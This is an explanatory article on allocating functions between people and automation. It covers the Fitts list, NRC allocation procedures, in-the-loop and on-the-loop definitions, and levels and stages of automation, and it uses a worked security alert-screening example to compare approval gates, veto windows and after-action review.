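# Function allocation between humans and automation: where to place human checkpoints in detection and response systems

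## Detection and response pipelines and the human checkpoint

Function allocation is the part of system design in which engineers decide which functions people perform, which machines perform and which they share. A function is something the system must do, described before anyone decides who or what will do it. Function allocation is part of human factors engineering, which fits equipment and procedures to the people who use them, and some regulators require it. The NRC, which licenses U.S. nuclear power plants, expects applicants to give a technical basis for every allocation. Its review guide, NUREG-0711, arranges functions in a hierarchy, with removing heat from the reactor near the top and operating a single relief valve near the bottom. A designer may therefore assign the valve to software while operators and software share the larger function.

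The 2003 design standard of the FAA, the US aviation regulator, defines automation as a device or system independently performing a function that a person used to perform. By this definition, a smoke detector automates part of a night watchman's round.

Some allocations are easy, such as an action that a plant needs within seconds of a pump failing. The NRC guide assigns it to automation because operators are unlikely to notice the failure and respond that quickly. Allocation is harder in systems that detect and respond to rare, harmful events, as in security monitoring, medical screening, collision avoidance and air defence. The machine responds faster than a person but is wrong often enough to matter, and the person may know things that no sensor records. A common solution is a human checkpoint, a step at which a person examines a case and can change what happens next.

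### One event, from sensor to review

A detection and response pipeline is a chain of steps that senses events, flags suspicious ones, assesses them, chooses a response and carries it out. Suppose an outsider is guessing passwords for an account on a university server. In the first step, sensing, the server logs each failed login. In the next step, detection, an automated detector compares the log with a rule, such as fifty failures from one address within ten minutes, and flags any match as an alert. Normally nobody reviews the events it doesn't flag.

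Assessment means finding out what caused the alert. The address may belong to an attacker, or to a gateway shared by two hundred students, one of whom has a mail program that keeps sending an old password. The next steps are to choose a response (block the address, lock the account, keep watching, or do nothing) and carry it out, here by adding a firewall rule. In review, somebody checks whether the right address was blocked, lifts the block if it was not, and perhaps raises the threshold from fifty to a hundred.

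In *Design and Evaluation of a Controlled Post-Alert Incident Orchestration and Response Subsystem*, Huynh, Tang and colleagues (2026) built a pipeline of this kind to handle everything after the alert in educational networks. Fixed rules grade each alert by severity and pick the playbook, a response plan that staff wrote in advance. High-risk alerts can trigger an immediate block if policy allows it. Medium-risk alerts wait for an administrator, and low-risk ones go on a watchlist, where repeated activity can escalate them. The software checks a list of protected addresses when it first processes the alert and again just before it changes the firewall. It also records the administrator's approval separately from the execution, so that an approved block that fails at the firewall is not mistaken for a refusal. Huynh and colleagues tested the design in a laboratory with simulated alerts. The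 rules routed all 30 boundary cases as intended, which is good evidence that the routing works, but the test did not measure how well any detector tells attacks from ordinary traffic.

In organisations with large networks, a team called a security operations centre carries out the later steps by working through the alerts. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026), a survey of that work, separates detection from the alert screening that follows it. Tier 1 analysts do the first sorting, Tier 2 analysts investigate, and Tier 3 analysts do forensics and hunt for intruders. A centre may also put an automated filter between the detector and the analysts to suppress alerts that look harmless. If the filter suppresses the alert for a real attack, the analysts don't see that attack, just as they don't see one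 that the detector never flagged.

Official guidance has a similar structure. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, bases its incident-response recommendations on a six-function framework. Three of the functions (Detect, Respond and Recover) deal with the incident itself. Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Updated Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations* highlights high-priority recommendations that include continuous monitoring and using tools to filter large sets of events down to a subset.

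The same steps apply in other fields, but the time available varies enormously. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) gives the example of breast screening, where software flags likely abnormalities on a mammogram and a radiologist then reviews the image, considers the patient's history and decides whether to recommend further tests. A car's automatic emergency brake goes from sensing to action too quickly for the driver to correct it.

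### Where a person can stand

A detector can flag a harmless event (a false alarm) or let a real threat through (a miss). Which of these errors a person can catch depends on where the human checkpoint is in the pipeline.

The earliest place for human judgment is before any event arrives, when somebody sets the detector's threshold, lists the addresses that the software must never block, and decides which responses may run unattended. This is not strictly a checkpoint, since nobody examines a case, but it can serve the same purpose. Baum and Laux point out that a person who cannot intervene in emergency braking may still be able to adjust its sensitivity or trigger distance in advance. Such rules can prevent a whole class of errors. For example, if the mail gateway is on the protected list, the software will never cut off the university's mail by blocking it. But rules don't prevent errors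 in individual cases that fit the rule but where the response is still wrong, like that of the student with the old password. Moving the threshold also only trades one kind of error for the other, since a higher threshold means fewer false alarms and more misses.

An approval gate holds the automated response until a person approves it. The reviewer can stop a false alarm before it harms anyone, but a real attack continues while the case waits, and the reviewer may mistakenly reject a real alert.

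With a veto window, the machine acts after a set time unless a person stops it. No response therefore counts as approval, even if the reviewer is away, whereas at an approval gate it blocks the action. A veto window catches a false alarm only if someone looks at the case, recognises the error and objects in time. The NRC guide describes arrangements similar to both. Under "operation by consent", automation takes over a function when personnel direct it to, which is close to an approval gate. Under "operation by exception", automation runs by itself except in predefined circumstances that require manual action. This resembles a veto window, but a veto window lets the person object to any case.

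In after-action review, a person confirms or reverses an action the machine has already taken. It differs from the two arrangements above because the action takes effect before the review. Elapsed time has little to do with this distinction, since a decision held in a batch for a week until somebody releases it is still reviewed before it takes effect. After-action review catches false alarms late, so its value depends on how much of the action people can undo. An administrator can lift a firewall block in seconds but cannot give back the hour in which students could not submit their exams, and nobody can undo an interceptor missile's strike on an airliner.

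None of these reviewers will ever see a miss, because a missed attack produces no alert for them to review. To find misses, somebody has to audit a sample of the events that the detector did not flag, since there are far too many to read them all. An audit rarely stops the attack it turns up, which may be days old by then. It is more useful to the people who set the rules, who can use it to estimate how much the detector lets through. It does not help with false alarms, which are all among the flagged events.

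Commercial products let customers choose between some of these checkpoint positions. Microsoft's Defender for Endpoint, which watches an organisation's computers for malicious software, can remove threats automatically or wait for approval first. Microsoft's *Automation levels in automated investigation and remediation capabilities* recommends the automatic setting, under which administrators can see each action in a history list and undo it. Microsoft moved the default from approval to automatic action for customers who had opted into its public previews, as israelcohen (2021) announced on the company's blog in *Microsoft Defender for Endpoint*. Those customers went from an approval gate to after-action review, or to no checkpoint at all if nobody opens the history list.

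### "In the loop" and "on the loop"

Most public discussion uses a shorthand for such arrangements, in which the human is "in the loop" or "on the loop". DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, a law-journal article on US military policy, finds the expression as early as 1965, in a review for NASA that sorted closed-loop control systems by whether they had a human in the loop. For weapons, Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) gives definitions that later writers often repeat. A weapon with a human in the loop selects targets and delivers force only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it does both on its own, but an operator can override it. With the human out of the loop, it needs no human input. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds a person "over the loop", who sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance, and so sees harm to an individual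 late.

Baum and Laux give the most exact definitions. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce an output without that person's contribution, and on the loop if the process produces its output by default but the person can prevent, change or override it. They compare the first role to a gate and the second to a switch. Someone at an approval gate is therefore in the loop, while someone with a veto window is on the loop. They argue that the two roles differ in kind, although scales that rank levels of automation place them at adjacent levels.

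Even this definition is too coarse to design a system from. Baum and Laux count three different people as on the loop: one who watches in real time, one who reads the logs afterwards, and one who set the limits beforehand. Any of the three would satisfy a contract that requires "a human on the loop", but they catch different errors at different times.

Other definitions conflict outright. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* recommend in-the-loop, on-the-loop and in-command approaches. According to a summary by the law firm Kramer Levin, *European Commission Issues Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, they define in-the-loop as the "capability for human intervention in every decision cycle". A veto window gives a person that capability, so it would be in the loop under the European wording and on the loop under the military one. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence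 (HCAI)* (2026) extends the loop to requirements, design, development and governance. These conflicts may partly reflect the term's origins. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the current usage to three fields that gave the person different roles: preventing unintended harm in aviation, authorising consequential actions in the debate on autonomous weapons, and providing training feedback in machine learning.

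Whether a human is in the loop or on it also depends on what the process is taken to include. DiNapoli gives the example of adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. The driver is in the loop if the process includes deciding to switch the system on and steering the car, but on the loop if it includes only managing speed and distance.

The phrase "in the loop" also sets no minimum for what the person does. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a control loop, in which instructions flow back to the machine, from an information loop, in which someone is only kept informed, as when a colleague promises to keep you in the loop. A system can therefore be advertised as having a control loop when it only keeps a person informed. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) adds that a checkpoint provides no oversight if the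 person approves everything as a matter of routine, and Human Rights Watch had already treated a weapon under very limited supervision as effectively out of the loop.

To write a specification that somebody can build and test, a designer has to state which step the person is involved in, what the person sees there, what happens if they do nothing, how long they have to respond, and whether anyone can undo the result.

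### Four quantities and a running example

The specification also needs numbers, because the load on a checkpoint depends on what the detector sends it. A hypothetical security system screens 100,000 events a day, of which 20 are attacks. Its detector has a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 0.5%.

| Quantity | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of all events that are real threats | 20 of 100,000, or 0.02% |
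| Hit rate | Share of real threats that the detector flags | 18 of 20, or 90% |
| False-alarm rate | Share of harmless events that the detector flags | about 500 of 99,980, or 0.5% |
| Positive predictive value | Share of alerts that are real threats | 18 of about 518, or 3.5% |

The detector therefore produces about 518 alerts a day, 18 of them real. The other two attacks are among the roughly 99,480 unflagged events.

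These figures follow mostly from the low base rate of attacks, though people seeing them for the first time often blame the detector. The 0.5% false alarm rate applies to nearly 100,000 harmless events, while the 90% detection rate applies to only 20 attacks. The FAA standard warns designers that when a dangerous event is improbable, the odds that an alarm is true can be low even for a very sensitive warning system. Real conditions can be much worse than in this example. Ndichu and colleagues cite measurements from one large operational environment where only about 0.01% of daily alerts, or one in ten thousand, were linked to a true attack, though other sites may differ widely.

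The false-alarm rate is easy to confuse with the share of alerts that are false. In the example, the false-alarm rate is 0.5%, but 96.5% of alerts are false. A vendor could truthfully quote the first figure and an analyst the second about the same product.

The last inputs in the example describe the human reviewer, who needs 5 minutes per alert. The reviewer passes an alert by judging it to be an attack and sending it on for action. The reviewer passes 85% of the real alerts and wrongly passes 10% of the false ones.

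Wherever a designer puts this reviewer, the checkpoint affects delay, judgement and the operator's task. Delay is the time between the alert and the action, including any wait for a free reviewer. Judgement covers how many right and wrong decisions the detector and reviewer make together, and how far the machine's flag sways the reviewer. The operator's task is the work left for someone who spends the day reviewing 18 attacks and about 500 false alarms. It is an open question whether that work maintains or erodes the skill that made a human check worthwhile.

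## Dividing functions by comparing what people and machines do well

Systematic work on function allocation began with a 1951 report on the future of air navigation and traffic control, which the psychologist Paul Fitts edited for the US National Research Council. He and nine co-authors looked for a general way to divide work between people and machines, and offered 11 statements about which is better at what. Engineers call these statements the Fitts list, or MABA-MABA, short for "men are better at, machines are better at". A designer who follows the list literally would automate whatever machines do better and leave the rest to people.

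| Ability | Better in 1951 | Position today |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | People | Overtaken by sensors |
| Perceiving patterns of light and sound | People | Overtaken in many tasks, such as face recognition |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | People | Disputed |
| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling the relevant part | People | Overtaken |
| Reasoning inductively, from cases to a rule | People | Partly overtaken, by machine learning |
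| Exercising judgement | People | Disputed; statistical predictions rival it in some fields |
| Responding quickly and applying great force smoothly | Machines | Still true |
| Performing repetitive, routine tasks | Machines | Still true |
| Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely | Machines | Still true |
| Reasoning deductively, including calculation | Machines | Still true |
| Doing many different things at once | Machines | Still true |

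All the changes favour machines. *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us* (2025), a literature review by Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues at the NRC, notes that machines now equal or surpass people at some tasks that once seemed uniquely human. Read literally, the list therefore leaves people with less to do each decade. Most later methods still reserve decisions for people because, according to the review, machines cannot yet develop and exercise judgement and expertise. That assessment was made in December 2025 and may become outdated as quickly as the earlier entries did.

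Fitts and his co-authors claimed less for the list than many of its later users did. They wrote that they could not foresee what engineers would be able to build, and they named cost, training, maintenance and keeping up skills as other grounds for allocating functions. They urged great caution in assuming that a person can monitor a complex automatic machine and take over when it breaks down. They also described four possible arrangements for air traffic control, ranging from fully automatic control to human control aided by better displays, so they did not think that every function had to be assigned entirely to people or entirely to machines. By 1962 Fitts himself was calling the attempt to make a list "trivial and somewhat misleading".

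### From a list to a procedure

The list compares abilities in general, but a designer has to allocate a particular function in a particular system. Early car makers could do this by trial and error, because they drove their own cars and could take a new design from concept to road test in 6 to 18 months. Nuclear plants take years to build, and the people who design them do not operate them. Pulliam, Price and colleagues (1983) make this comparison in *A Methodology for Allocating Nuclear Power Plant Control Functions* to explain why complex systems need a deliberate procedure. Their company had earlier searched the histories of US military projects, where regulations already required function allocation, and found no case in which designers had allocated control functions in an orderly way across a whole system.

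Pulliam and colleagues wrote their method for the NRC, which published it as NUREG/CR-3331, along with a companion volume, NUREG/CR-2623, that reviews the earlier literature. One of their changes was to rate people and machines separately rather than in a single comparison, because a machine will not necessarily do well at a task that people do badly. People and machines are both good at sorting slow-moving objects by size, and neither is good at weighing many conflicting values. Pulliam and colleagues place each function on a chart with one axis for how well a person would perform it and another for how well a machine would. If only one would perform it well, the choice is easy. If both would, the designer can decide on other grounds, such as cost. If neither would, the designer has to divide the function differently or change the design.

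Harold Price, one of the co-authors, published this decision matrix under his own name in 1985. *A Generalized Framework for Human-Machine Function Allocation* (Huang, She and colleagues, 2024) lists it among the main methods in the field, but reports that critics find such methods hard to transfer from one kind of system to another.

The matrix is part of a longer procedure that begins with functions where designers have no real choice. Automation is mandatory where regulations require it, where people could not survive, or where the system has to react faster than a person can. Human control may be mandatory where somebody has to develop a strategy, recognise a trend, or decide what an event means and how much it matters. Designers apply these tests to the whole system, then to each subsystem, then to its parts. For the remaining functions, they compare human and machine abilities, check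 that the options are technically and economically feasible, and assign each function to a person, a machine or a combination.

Earlier methods stopped at this point, but Pulliam and colleagues treat the resulting allocation as a hypothesis that designers have to test. Designers check every function assigned to people against the limits of human perception, speed and reliability, and check whether the cost is acceptable. They also check whether the human functions together make a workable job, which should be coherent, make the operator feel supported and important, and fit into a reasonable structure of authority. If an allocation fails a test, the designers revise it or reconsider the equipment, and repeat the cycle. Early in a project they have to test by reasoning, but once there is a mock-up or prototype they can test with real operators.

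One of these tests concerns what the operator will still know about a function after a machine takes it over. Pulliam and colleagues give the example of a device that automatically keeps the pressuriser, a vessel in the reactor's cooling system, at a set level. When a small leak begins, the device makes up the loss from the reserves, and the operator may notice nothing until an alarm sounds. The operator first responds by trying to increase the flow from the reserves, which are already empty. The device worked correctly, and the operator's response was sensible given what the operator knew. Pulliam and colleagues therefore require designers to supply the missing information and to give operators some activity that makes them use it.

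The procedure relies on expert judgement throughout. Pulliam and colleagues recommend a panel of design engineers, human factors specialists, experienced operators and others, with written records of the alternatives and the reasons for each choice. They expect several hundred decisions in every cycle, so they would rather have the team leader settle a disagreement quickly and test the result than have the panel try to perfect each decision. They claim only that the procedure ensures designers consider allocation in an orderly way, not that it solves the allocation problem.

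The NRC's current review guide, NUREG-0711, dates from 2012, but according to Dickerson and colleagues its main technical basis for function allocation is still the 1983 literature review. Applicants allocate functions with a structured method, which they repeat as the design develops. They then do a task analysis of the functions given to people, studying more closely what the person has to do. In *Addressing Function Allocation for the Digital Transformation of Existing Nuclear Power Plants*, Kovesdi (2022) describes an industry version with 17 steps and finds several weaknesses in the guidance. It offers little on teamwork, and it suits new plants better than old ones, where the owner has to buy an approved control system that can be configured in only a few ways. Very few worked examples are public, so there is little evidence on whether following the procedure leads to better allocations.

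### Applying the procedure to the alert system

A designer can start by asking whether complete automation is mandatory and whether it is achievable, two questions from the conference paper *Function Allocation* (2025). If either answer is no, people and machines have to share the work. In the example system that screens 100,000 events a day, complete automation is achievable in a crude sense, since software could block the source of all 518 daily alerts. But no rule requires this, and it would mean acting against about 500 harmless events a day. The designer therefore has to consider each step of the pipeline separately.

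The procedure assigns sensing and detection to software. A team that spent only five seconds on each event would need about 139 hours a day, or more than 17 full shifts, to look for 20 attacks. The work is also repetitive, and machines were already better than people at repetitive work before 1951. Setting the detector's threshold is a separate function, which the procedure assigns to people because weighing false alarms against misses is a value judgement.

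Assessment is harder to allocate. The matrix requires ratings for both people and software, but the example gives figures only for the human reviewer, who passes 85% of real alerts and 10% of false ones. Until it had run a trial, a team planning such a system would often also lack figures for software that investigates an alert and decides whether it is real. The mandatory tests don't settle the allocation either. Five minutes per alert is far too slow for emergency braking, but whether it is too slow for password guessing depends on how soon the attacker is likely to succeed.

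Choosing a response also involves a value judgement, because blocking an address may stop an intruder but cut off two hundred students. This is a reason to give the function to a person. But the procedure does not determine whether that person should make the judgement once, by writing a rule, or separately for every alert.

People and software can both carry out the response well, since adding a firewall rule is simple. The designer can therefore choose between them based on cost and speed, which favour software. Reviewing a block afterwards takes the same abilities as assessing the alert beforehand, because someone has to find out what caused the alert to decide whether the block was right. The comparison is incomplete for review for the same reason that it is incomplete for assessment.

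If the designer provisionally gives assessment to people, the next test is whether the job is workable. At 5 minutes each, 518 alerts take about 43 hours a day, more than five full shifts, and more than 96% of them are false alarms. Such a job probably does not meet the requirement that operators should feel their work is important. The designer might then divide assessment into two functions. Software would look up who owns the address, whether many people share it and what it did last week, and the reviewer would judge the result. This should shorten the review, but it also changes the task, so the 85% and 10% figures might no longer apply and the team would have to measure them again. Repeating the cycle is much easier here than in a power plant, because the team can change a detection rule in an afternoon.

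This process gives the designer a machine that detects, a person who assesses and a machine that acts. That division fits an approval gate, a veto window and an after-action review equally well. In all three, the same person judges the same alert with the same abilities, so comparing abilities can show that a human checkpoint is worth having but not where to put it.

### Can people and machines be compared at all?

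In 1963 Jordan accepted the facts in the various versions of the Fitts list but rejected comparing people with machines. He argued that a machine can replace a person to the extent that the two are comparable, so a designer who describes both in the same terms will end up designing people out of the system. He saw people and machines as complementary, because people are flexible but inconsistent and machines are the opposite, and he thought the designer's task was to combine them.

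A defender of the list can reply that its human entries were abilities nobody in 1951 could describe precisely enough to build into a machine. Inductive reasoning was the main example. This reply is weaker now because machine learning lets software derive rules from examples without an engineer spelling them out. Jordan's own proposal, meanwhile, gives the designer little help with particular decisions. In the alert system, the detector applies the same threshold at every hour, while the reviewer may remember that an exam is under way. They complement each other, but this doesn't settle whether the software may block an address before the reviewer has looked at it.

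Another objection is that designers lack the data to make the comparison. Pulliam and colleagues raised this against earlier methods, several of which relied on large collections of standard human performance figures that did not exist. The available figures mostly covered physical tasks such as typing or steering, where an observer can measure what the person does. In mental tasks, the visible action reveals very little. When an analyst clicks a button to pass an alert, the click does not show which evidence they considered or what they expected to happen next. Pulliam and colleagues added that even with complete data, too many variables would interact for any formula to produce the allocation.

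They structured expert judgement and tested its results, which is reasonable for a plant that does not exist yet. A team with an alert system already running can do better by calculating its own rates instead of using a handbook, because its reviewers make hundreds of decisions a day. This works only if someone later establishes which alerts were real. The rate for real attacks takes longer to measure than the rate for false alarms, since only 18 of the 518 daily alerts are real.

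Kovesdi describes a further objection, the leftover problem. Designers automate whatever is technically feasible and give the operator the rest, whether or not the remaining tasks belong together. The 1983 procedure addresses this by testing the operator's job as a whole, but only after the designers have made a provisional allocation, when they may already be attached to it. The version for evaluating an existing control room is weaker still, because it omits the tests of cost, job satisfaction and the overall human factors structure. Many organisations add a human checkpoint to a pipeline that is already running, so they would be using this version, which lacks the most direct check for leftovers.

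### The substitution myth

The most radical criticism came from Dekker and Woods, who in 2002 attacked what Sarter and colleagues had called the substitution myth, the belief that a machine can take over a person's function and leave everything else unchanged. They argued that the strengths and weaknesses of people and computers are not fixed, because exploiting a computer's strength creates new strengths and weaknesses in the people who work with it, often unexpected ones. They recommended that developers ask how to make the automation a good team player instead of asking who does what.

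The alert system illustrates their point. Before the detector existed, an administrator might have read the login records directly and learned what ordinary traffic looks like. The reviewer now sees only what the detector has flagged. The 85% figure applies to that reviewer working with that detector and might differ with another detector. Price's matrix doesn't show this dependence because the designer rates the person and the machine on separate axes.

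The engineers had recognized some of the problem. The Fitts report warned that a pilot who relies too much on the autopilot may lose some manual skill. Pulliam and colleagues observed that every new system relieves people of some tasks and creates others, and their repeated testing is meant to catch such effects. But a designer can test only for effects that somebody has thought of or that appear in a prototype, and Dekker and Woods are right that some will appear only in use.

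Their advice to abandon the question of who does what is harder to accept. Lintern replied that nobody who wants to work with engineers can seriously give up a concrete interest in function allocation. In the alert system, someone has to decide whether the software has permission to change the firewall. If the designers refuse to discuss this, whoever installs the software will decide it by accepting or changing a default setting.

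The Fitts list can also be defended without claiming that designers should follow it. In 2000 Fuld argued that function allocation is a useful theory but not a practical method. As a theory, the list is mostly right about which functions designers automate. In aviation, robotics and driving, machines mostly collect data and handle routine control, while people diagnose, plan and decide. The list is also short and easy to understand, and observations could disprove it, whereas advice to build good team players is hard to disprove. This helps explain why engineers still cite it after more than 70 years. However, a theory can correctly predict what designers choose even when they choose badly. Designers who automated everything they could and left the rest to operators would produce much the same pattern.

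### The NRC staff review of 2025

Dickerson and colleagues reviewed the literature to find out whether anyone had produced a better method since 1983. They posted the review as a preprint on 18 December 2025, and the journal *Energies* published a revised version on 31 December. They searched three databases and screened 8,729 sources by title. After reading abstracts and then full texts, and following up reference lists, they kept 123 sources. Of these, 39% described qualitative methods, 24% quantitative methods, 27% a mixture, and 10% fitted none of these categories. Quantitative methods were not significantly newer than qualitative ones, which suggests that the field has not moved steadily from judgement towards measurement.

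These percentages are more accurate for the 123 sources than for the field as a whole. To keep the work manageable, the reviewers did not screen the results of any search term that returned more than 1,000 items, which affected broad topics such as function allocation itself. They relied on the reference lists to find what they had missed. They also left out research on driving because they considered its human tasks too different from those in a nuclear plant.

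Few of the sources mention the Fitts list by name, but its influence shows in nearly all those that discuss keeping people involved, which leave decisions to a person and routine work to the machine. Many of them also recommend adaptive automation, in which the division of work changes during operation. In one study that Dickerson and colleagues describe, a person and a robot assemble a device together. If the person slows down or makes too many errors, the robot takes on more of the tasks until the person's performance recovers. An alert system could work similarly, with software closing the least suspicious alerts whenever the queue grew too long.

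An earlier evaluation, which Dickerson and colleagues summarise, found that the NRC's guidance on adaptive systems covers monitoring and failure detection but does not adequately cover how to configure the systems, what should trigger a change, or how the operator's role shifts when a change occurs. Huang and colleagues propose a procedure that includes such triggers. They first exclude options that exceed the abilities of the person or the machine, then exclude those that don't suit the current situation, and finally compare the rest on criteria such as safety, efficiency and workload. In one of their sample rules, a person's suitability for a function falls to 40 when time is short and to 0 when there is not enough time. They offer these numbers only as examples, so a designer would still have to find the real values. They also write that dynamic allocation is not yet used in practice in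 complex safety-critical systems.

Dickerson and colleagues find the categories in older methods too narrow. Those methods divide functions between people and automation, but a new reactor may also depend on artificial intelligence and on passive safety features, such as cooling water that circulates without a pump. The researchers propose that designers consider all of these together, without first assuming who or what should perform a function. They also want designers to trace how human mistakes in design or maintenance could spread through the system, since a passive feature can fail if someone leaves a valve closed. In the password example, a designer who considered only the detector and the reviewer would miss the nearest thing to a passive feature, a second login step such as a code sent to the user's phone. That step makes a guessed password far less useful, whether or not anyone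 reviews the alert.

### Measuring an allocation

All these methods need some way to tell whether one allocation is better than another. Johnson, in *Methodology to Support Dynamic Function Allocation Policies*, reports on a project for NASA that ended in 2010, in which So-Young Kim, Amy Pritchett, Karen Feigh and others developed measures for this purpose. They considered the usual advice, for example that automation should be a good team member and not clumsy, too vague to distinguish between two similar designs. From the literature they drew eight issues that can make an allocation bad, and they defined measures for each:

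- the person's workload;
- incoherence, when the functions given to one performer do not fit together;
- mismatches between responsibility and authority;
- interruptions by the automation;
- operation of the automation outside the conditions it can handle;
- obstacles to people adapting their way of working to the situation;
- instability in the person's work, such as events they cannot predict;
- poor performance of the mission as a whole.

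The team tested the measures on a computer model of an airliner descending towards an airport. They compared four allocations of work between the pilot and the automation. In the most automated, which did not yet exist, air traffic controllers sent their instructions directly to the flight computer. In the least automated, the pilot did most of the work by hand. The team combined the four allocations with four scenarios (a normal descent, a late descent, an unexpected change of route and an unexpected tailwind), three styles of pilot attention and three limits on how much the pilot could do at once, giving 144 combinations. The test could show whether the measures distinguish between allocations, but it could not show how real pilots would behave, because the pilot was also a model.

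The measure of mismatched responsibility and authority is especially relevant to human checkpoints. In the most automated design, the flight computer controls the aircraft, but the pilot is still responsible for noticing problems. The pilot therefore has to monitor functions assigned to the machine, and the team counted this monitoring as work that the allocation itself creates. The same can happen in the alert system. If the software blocks addresses on its own authority but an analyst is accountable for any student who is locked out, the analyst has to keep checking the blocks. A staffing plan based only on the functions assigned to people will leave out the hours spent checking.

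## Levels and stages of automation

Levels of automation describe whether software waits for a person before it acts, which a comparison of human and machine abilities leaves open. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) set out the best-known scale in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report on remotely operated undersea vehicles. Sheridan later explained in *Modeling Human–System Interaction* that they proposed the scale to counter a popular notion that a system is either automated or not.

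### The ten levels

The original table is three pages long, and later writers usually condense it (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*). Most use the short version in Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. The table below paraphrases that version and adds an example from the alert system for each level.

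| Level | What the computer does | In the alert system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help, so the person makes every decision and takes every action | An administrator reads the login records and edits the firewall |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | Software lists every possible response |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Software lists the two responses that suit a shared address |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Software recommends a block, and the analyst adds it or does something else |
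| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Approval gate |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Veto window |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | After-action review, if the analyst can lift the block |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | A history list that the analyst has to open |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it selects the case for reporting | A notice only for blocks that affect more than 100 users |
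| 10 | Decides and acts without reference to the person | A block that nobody hears about |

The reviewer sees the same proposal at levels 5 and 6. But if nobody is on duty for a day, the software acts on none of the 518 alerts at level 5 and on all of them at level 6.

From level 7 upwards, the software acts before anyone can object, and the levels differ in what the person learns afterwards. People cannot review or reverse a block they do not know about. Microsoft's recommended setting for Defender records automatic actions in a history list, so it operates at level 8 for a customer who gets no other notice of them.

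The scale omits some things that a checkpoint depends on. It does not record whether anyone can undo the action, so blocking traffic at a firewall and launching an interceptor missile can both be at level 7. It also does not specify how long a veto window lasts. In the 1978 wording of level 6, the computer informs the person "in plenty of time to stop it", while the 2000 version allows only a restricted time. A window of ten seconds and one of ten hours are both level 6, but a reviewer who needs five minutes per alert can use only the longer one.

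The two versions also differ at the bottom of the scale. *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019) says that at the lowest levels of the 1978 scale, a person does everything until the computer carries out the decision. At level 1 of the short version, the person also carries out the decision. An analyst who chooses a response unaided and then clicks a button to have software edit the firewall is therefore at level 1 of the original scale but has no exact place in the short version, which most people use.

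Critics complained that the scale does not help designers choose a level. Sheridan replies in *Modeling Human–System Interaction* that the scale in the 1978 report was never meant to do so. Researchers still use it to describe systems. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025) applied it to software that helps people explore data through charts and found examples of only five of the ten levels. The highest was the level at which a system acts by itself and then informs the user. The review also found a case in which developers moved down the scale. Voyager, a program that recommends charts, specified their whole design, while its successor, Voyager 2, specified part of the design and let users edit the rest.

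### Four stages, each with its own level

Parasuraman and colleagues observed that the ten levels mainly describe choosing and carrying out an action, although machines also automate the work that comes before. They therefore divided automation into four stages, which correspond to a simple account of how people process information:

- acquiring information, as when a sensor scans an area or software highlights certain records;
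- analysing it, for example by predicting an aircraft's path or combining several readings into one;
- choosing an action, to which the ten levels apply most directly;
- carrying the action out, as when a photocopier sorts and staples pages that somebody would otherwise handle.

Each of the four stages has its own level of automation, from low to high. "A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation" gives the example of THAAD, an American missile defence system. THAAD has fairly high levels of automation for gathering information, analysing it and choosing an action, but a low level for carrying the action out, because a person controls the launch. Averaging the four levels would hide that human control, which is the most important fact about the design.

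In the model's procedure, designers decide which stages to automate, choose a provisional level for each, and evaluate how that level would affect the person. The primary criteria are mental workload, situation awareness, complacency and loss of skill. Complacency means checking an automated function too little because it usually works. For example, if software that recommends a response reduces workload but analysts stop looking at the evidence, the designers try a lower level and evaluate again. They repeat this until they have an acceptable range of levels for each stage.

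Parasuraman and colleagues then apply secondary criteria, above all the reliability of the automation and the loss a wrong decision or action causes. They define risk as the loss from an error multiplied by its probability. In the alert system, an automatic block has a 96.5% chance of hitting a harmless source. If a wrong block loses one student an hour of work, the expected loss is just under an hour per alert. If it cuts off a gateway that two hundred students share for an hour, the expected loss is 193 hours. The acceptable level of automation may therefore differ between the two cases, even though the probability of error is the same.

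Parasuraman and colleagues accept high levels of automation for gathering and analysing information if the automation is reliable. For choosing actions, they accept high levels only where the risk is low or a person has no time to respond. These criteria are more specific than most advice from the ability lists, but they have no thresholds. A designer who expects some loss of situation awareness still has to estimate the loss from experiments and decide how much is too much.

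### The alert system as a profile

In the alert system, moving the checkpoint changes only part of the profile.

| Stage | Approval gate | Veto window | After-action review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Software logs all 100,000 events | Same | Same |
| Analysing information | Software flags 518 events, and a person judges each alert before the action | Software flags 518 events, and a person judges those they reach in time | Software flags 518 events, and a person judges alerts after the action |
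| Choosing an action | Level 5 | Level 6 | Level 7 |
| Carrying out the action | Software edits the firewall | Same | Same |

The analysis stage contains two functions with different levels of automation. The detector applies its rule to every event without human help, while the reviewer does nearly all the work of finding out what caused an alert. A medium level for the whole stage would not describe either function accurately.

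Other design changes alter different rows. Suppose the software looks up the background of each address but proposes no response. The analyst chooses one and the software carries it out. Analysis is now more automated than at the approval gate, while the choice of action drops to level 1. An analyst might find this job more interesting than approving proposals, although each case could take longer.

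The profile can also reveal decisions that designers do not recognize as decisions. If an automated filter closes 300 of the 518 alerts because they look harmless, it has decided to do nothing about them. That decision is automated at level 8 if analysts can look up the closed alerts and at level 10 if they cannot. A designer who classifies the filter as part of information analysis could claim that people make all the decisions, even though most alerts never reach a person.

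One system can also have several profiles at once. In the school-network system that Huynh and colleagues built, the choice of action is at level 7 or higher for alerts that trigger an immediate block and at level 5 for those that wait for an administrator. An accurate description of the design therefore needs a separate profile for each class of alert.

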